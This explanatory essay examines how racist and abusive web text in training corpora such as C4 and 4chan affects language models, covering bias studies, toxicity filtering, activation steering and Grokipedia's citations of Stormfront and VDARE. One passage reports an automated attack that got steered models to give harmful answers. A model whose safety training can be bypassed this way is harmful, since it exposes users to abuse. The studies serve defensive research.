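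Archived books are even harder to filter. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", ranked races by ability in *Hereditary Genius* (1869), which is long out of copyright. A library may publish the book with an introduction that explains its place in the history of racism. If the introduction is on a separate web page, the corpus stores it separately from Galton's chapters, and a filter that analyzes only the text of those chapters cannot detect that a library put them online as history.

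## What training on such text does to a model

Experiments show that adding abusive text to a model's training data, or removing it, changes how abusive the model's output is. None of these experiments varied the amount of race-science text, so they don't show whether training on it makes a model more likely to rank races by intelligence.

### Jews and Arabs in C4

Dodge and colleagues looked for a link between C4 and the answers of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on Google's T5. They gave it 294,000 questions, each naming people from two of 15 ethnic groups. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman were in the same class, and the model had to choose which was a bad driver, with no information favouring either answer. Each question had a counterpart with a flattering description in place of the insult. A group's score was the share of its questions on which the model chose it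 for the flattering description or chose the other group for the insult, so an unbiased model would give every group about 50%.

"Jewish" scored highest, at 67.1%, and "African" lowest, at 36.6%. "White" scored 56.5%, "Black" 39.3% and "Arab" 37.0%. The team also counted positive and negative words in C4. Positive words made up 73.2% of the total for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", so the two groups ranked in the same order in the corpus and the model. The team said that it had not shown a causal link.

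This is weak evidence. With only two groups, their order in the corpus would match their order in the model half the time by chance. The team chose the pair because its scores were extreme and the words were easy to search for, unlike "black", which often doesn't refer to people. The gap of 7.5 points also depends on the list of positive and negative words. Two other lists gave gaps of 2.0 and 1.4 points.

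The high score for "Jewish" also suggests that Stormfront had little influence on T5. Members in Hemphill's sample wrote "Jews" about 400 times as often as Reddit users did, presumably mostly with hostility, so we would expect a low score if the forum had much influence. Stormfront supplied only about three tokens per million in C4, and ordinary writing about Jewish people presumably outweighed it. The forum could still matter for narrower subjects, such as Holocaust denial, where it supplies a larger share of the relevant text.

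### Political opinions in three models

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared data and answers on eight policies, including restrictive migration, law and order, and expanded social welfare. They sampled the training data of three open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. A language model judged whether each political document supported or opposed a policy. If S documents support it and O oppose it, the stance of the dataset is

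$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. To measure the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and the instructions.

Models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with the stances in their training data. Pythia's correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant, and many of its answers were unusable.

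Each correlation rests on just eight points, one per policy. A bigger problem is that the corpora resemble one another. The stances of the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96. Suppose a model M has a correlation of r_MA with its own corpus A, and A has a correlation of r_AB with another corpus B. The model's correlation with B must then be at least

$$r_{MA}\,r_{AB} - \sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

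The opinions of OLMo 3's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its main corpus. Their correlation with any other corpus that correlates at 0.96 with the main one would be at least 0.77, even if the model never trained on it. A high correlation therefore can't show that a model's opinions came from the particular mix of documents in its corpus. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative, not causal.

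None of the eight policies concerns racial hierarchy. The closest is migration, which was VDARE's main subject, but many people want less immigration without believing that races differ in inborn intelligence.

### Training with less abusive text

To test whether a kind of text causes a model's behavior, researchers have to change a corpus and train a model on each version. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* describes 28 models trained this way, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the toxicity tests, the team took C4 without its word filter, removed every page with a Perspective toxicity score above a chosen threshold, and trained a new model on the rest.

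The researchers gave each model prompts likely to draw out abuse, some of them about gender, race or religion, and used Perspective to score the continuations. Separately, they trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested how well it classified new ones. The changes in the table are relative to a model trained on all the pages.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Detection of toxicity |
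|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Least toxic pages removed instead | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but discarded 39% of the text. C4's word list reduced toxic output about as much as Perspective with a threshold of 0.7, but removed 1.5 times as much text.

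Detection worsened mostly on DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. With the strictest filter, the score on DynaHate's last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen, a machine-written test set that includes implicit hate, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. ToxiGen is the closer of the two to polite racism, so the loss in detecting polite racism may be small. The losses from the milder filters could be noise, since the paper gives two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, and they differ by as much as 1.9 points.

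Quality filters increased toxic output by 7% to 11%, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that such filters keep most of the sentences that toxicity filters flag. But removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxic output, by 9.7%, and the team had no good explanation that accounted for both results.

The team advised developers to prioritise toxicity recognition during pretraining, even if the model then produces more toxic output, because they can reduce that output later.

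### Training with more 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on more abusive text is easier to correct. They trained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, mixed with posts from 4chan's politics board. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained two models on each mixture.

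Their main method of correction was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The team first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model. Each probe gives a direction v that points towards toxicity. In simplified form, steering replaces the activity h of the 30 heads with the best probes by

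$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength. The trouble is that v may overlap with the direction w of some harmless concept. Steering then shifts that concept too, by α times the overlap v · w. With an overlap of 0.8, a push of 8 units against toxicity moves the harmless concept by 6.4. Li and colleagues call the largest such overlap, ignoring its sign, the concept's entanglement.

In a toy model with more concepts than dimensions, rare concepts were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of the rare ones reduced the difference. The team therefore expected 4chan text to give toxicity a more distinct direction, so that steering would do less damage. The probes were indeed about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none.

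The table compares the C4 model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, which gave the best results after steering. Perspective scored the outputs for toxicity from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training data and correction | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| With 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
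| C4, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| With 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| With 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the C4 model, and loss barely rose. The benefit of the 4chan text is less clear with more steering. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss to about the same level as strong steering raised the C4 model's. At that level, the 4chan model was much less toxic on one test but slightly more toxic on the other.

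The rows for preference training may matter more in practice. This method trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and the model needs no adjustment while it writes. It barely changed the C4 model but greatly reduced the 4chan model's toxicity. Ordinary training on example answers gave the 4chan model only a small advantage, so the size of the advantage depends on the training method.

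Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack to make the models produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. This difference could easily be due to chance.

These doses are far larger than those in a real corpus. The smallest dose the team tried was 5%, and a 10% share is about 30,000 times Stormfront's estimated share of C4. Above 10%, toxicity after steering began to rise again. The experiment doesn't show that the Stormfront text in C4 makes models safer or noticeably more abusive.

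### Abusive language and beliefs about race

Both training experiments scored the output with Perspective, so they could miss a model that ranks races in polite language, which seems to be the most likely effect of training on race science. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* also used Perspective to select pages for removal, so many politely worded articles probably stayed in the corpus.

The 4chan posts must have included claims about race as well as insults, and the models may have learned both. But Li and colleagues measured how toxic the output was, not which claims about race the models would endorse. Dodge and colleagues came closer to measuring belief, using questions that test which groups a model associates with good or bad traits, but they didn't vary the training corpus.

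*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested the effect of removing medical text before training. The resulting models were only slightly worse at recognising medical text, and the gap closed as the models got larger. Toxicity may be different, according to the paper, because a model trained without medical text can recognise it by its unfamiliar words, while most of the words on toxic pages still appear in harmless contexts in the filtered training data.

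Race science is probably more like toxicity in this respect, because it shares its vocabulary with genetics and psychology. A model trained without *Mankind Quarterly* would still learn that vocabulary and might be worse at distinguishing a racist paper from a sound one, though this is a guess that could be tested.

A direct test would need several copies of the same open corpus. Researchers could remove race-science articles from one copy, repeat them many times in another, and use unrelated text to keep every copy the same length. They could then train several models on each copy and ask the models whether genes explain the gap in average test scores between Black and white Americans. They could also remove only the rebuttals from another copy, to test whether the balance between race science and rebuttals matters more than the amount of race science. They would have to question the models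 again after the usual chatbot training, which might erase any difference.

### Grokipedia's citations of Stormfront and VDARE

A chatbot can also use a website that was never in its training data, through a live search. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its chatbot Grok. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared the sources of 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the total, with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited Stormfront 42 times and VDARE 107 times. Wikipedia didn't cite Stormfront at all and cited VDARE at most once.

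These shares are tiny. Indicator's *grokipedia cites a nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*, Mantzarlis's preview of the study, reports that 6.0% of citations, or 2.6 million, went to sources that Wikipedia's editors distrust. That implies about 43 million citations in total, of which one in a million went to Stormfront.

The 42 citations don't prove that Grok trained on Stormfront. When a chatbot searches the web, a program fetches pages and adds their text to the prompt, and the model uses that text to write its answer. It can then link to a page published after its training ended. The link is evidence of what the system retrieved. A model could also have trained on every VDARE column and never cite one, because training doesn't attach a source to what a model learns.

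Musk's account of the project supports this reading. According to PolitiFact, he said on a podcast that the team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "research the rest of the internet" to correct and expand them. But xAI has not explained the process in much detail, and language models sometimes produce web addresses from memory, so only the system's search logs could show where each link came from.

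A citation isn't necessarily an endorsement. Poulson's *In defense of critical citations* points out that the 42 Stormfront citations appear on 15 pages about subjects related to white nationalism, where the forum can be a legitimate primary source. Judging the citations would mean reading those pages to see how each one uses the forum. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited fringe sites without warning readers about their reliability, but their example was the conspiracy site InfoWars.

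Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business linked to Wikipedia, but the study was independent of it. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a separate comparison of nearly 18,000 articles, which also found that a substantial number of Grokipedia's articles differed markedly from Wikipedia's in sourcing and political leaning.

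Search and training need separate controls because a chatbot can still find VDARE online after the site is removed from a training corpus, and blocking it in search doesn't remove what the model has already learned. Each can also affect the other. For example, if a crawler collects a Grokipedia article that repeats a claim from VDARE, the claim enters the next corpus under Grokipedia's domain, and a blocklist that lists only VDARE won't filter it out.

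### The case for removing such text

Nikolaev and Mattheis call it an open question whether builders should remove such text or keep it with proper context. They warn that a model may repeat extremist passages word for word, including to children, and may make such views seem normal by mentioning extremist authors without comment.

The best evidence for removing such text is that the strictest Perspective filter halved toxic output. Correcting a model afterwards is less reliable. Gehman and colleagues trained existing models further on non-toxic text, which made their unprompted output less abusive. But some prompts still led to abusive output, and the team asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic text from pretraining.

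Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that later training bypasses a model's ability to produce abuse without erasing it, and that further training can restore it, even by accident. They take this as a reason to give the model a clearer representation of toxicity. It is also a good reason to leave such text out of the training data for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't make users keep the steering on. Without steering, the model they trained on 4chan text was more abusive than the one they trained without it.

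### The case for keeping it with context

People who would keep the text argue that a model needs to recognise racism in order to moderate a forum, explain a historical document or answer a user who repeats a claim from American Renaissance. Removal also takes out harmless writing by and about minorities, as measurements of C4 have shown. The strongest experimental support for keeping the text is the drop in detection after strict filtering and the 4chan model's response to preference training.

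Adding context can mean rewriting a page, as Maini and colleagues did with the lynching postcard, or labelling it. Li and colleagues tested other researchers' labelling method, which puts a sentence before each text saying whether the text is toxic. After training, the user asks the model for a non-toxic post. This reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on the ToxiGen prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

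The toxicity labels could backfire for race science because they came from Perspective, which might well mark a polite article on racial differences in intelligence as non-toxic. The model would then learn to produce such articles when a user asked for something harmless.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models' conduct more than filtering out discussion of misbehaving ones did. By analogy, adding good rebuttals of race science might help more than deleting the originals. But a finding about conduct may not carry over to factual claims about race, and the paper acknowledges that some harmful material may still need filtering. It suggests adding good examples, putting bad ones in context and removing the most harmful.

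Developers who keep race science in the training data and add context, such as a rebuttal, still have to identify the articles first, but their mistakes are less harmful than a filter's. Wrongly filtering out a sound genetics paper removes it from the training data, whereas adding an unnecessary note about the limits of racial categories leaves the research in place.
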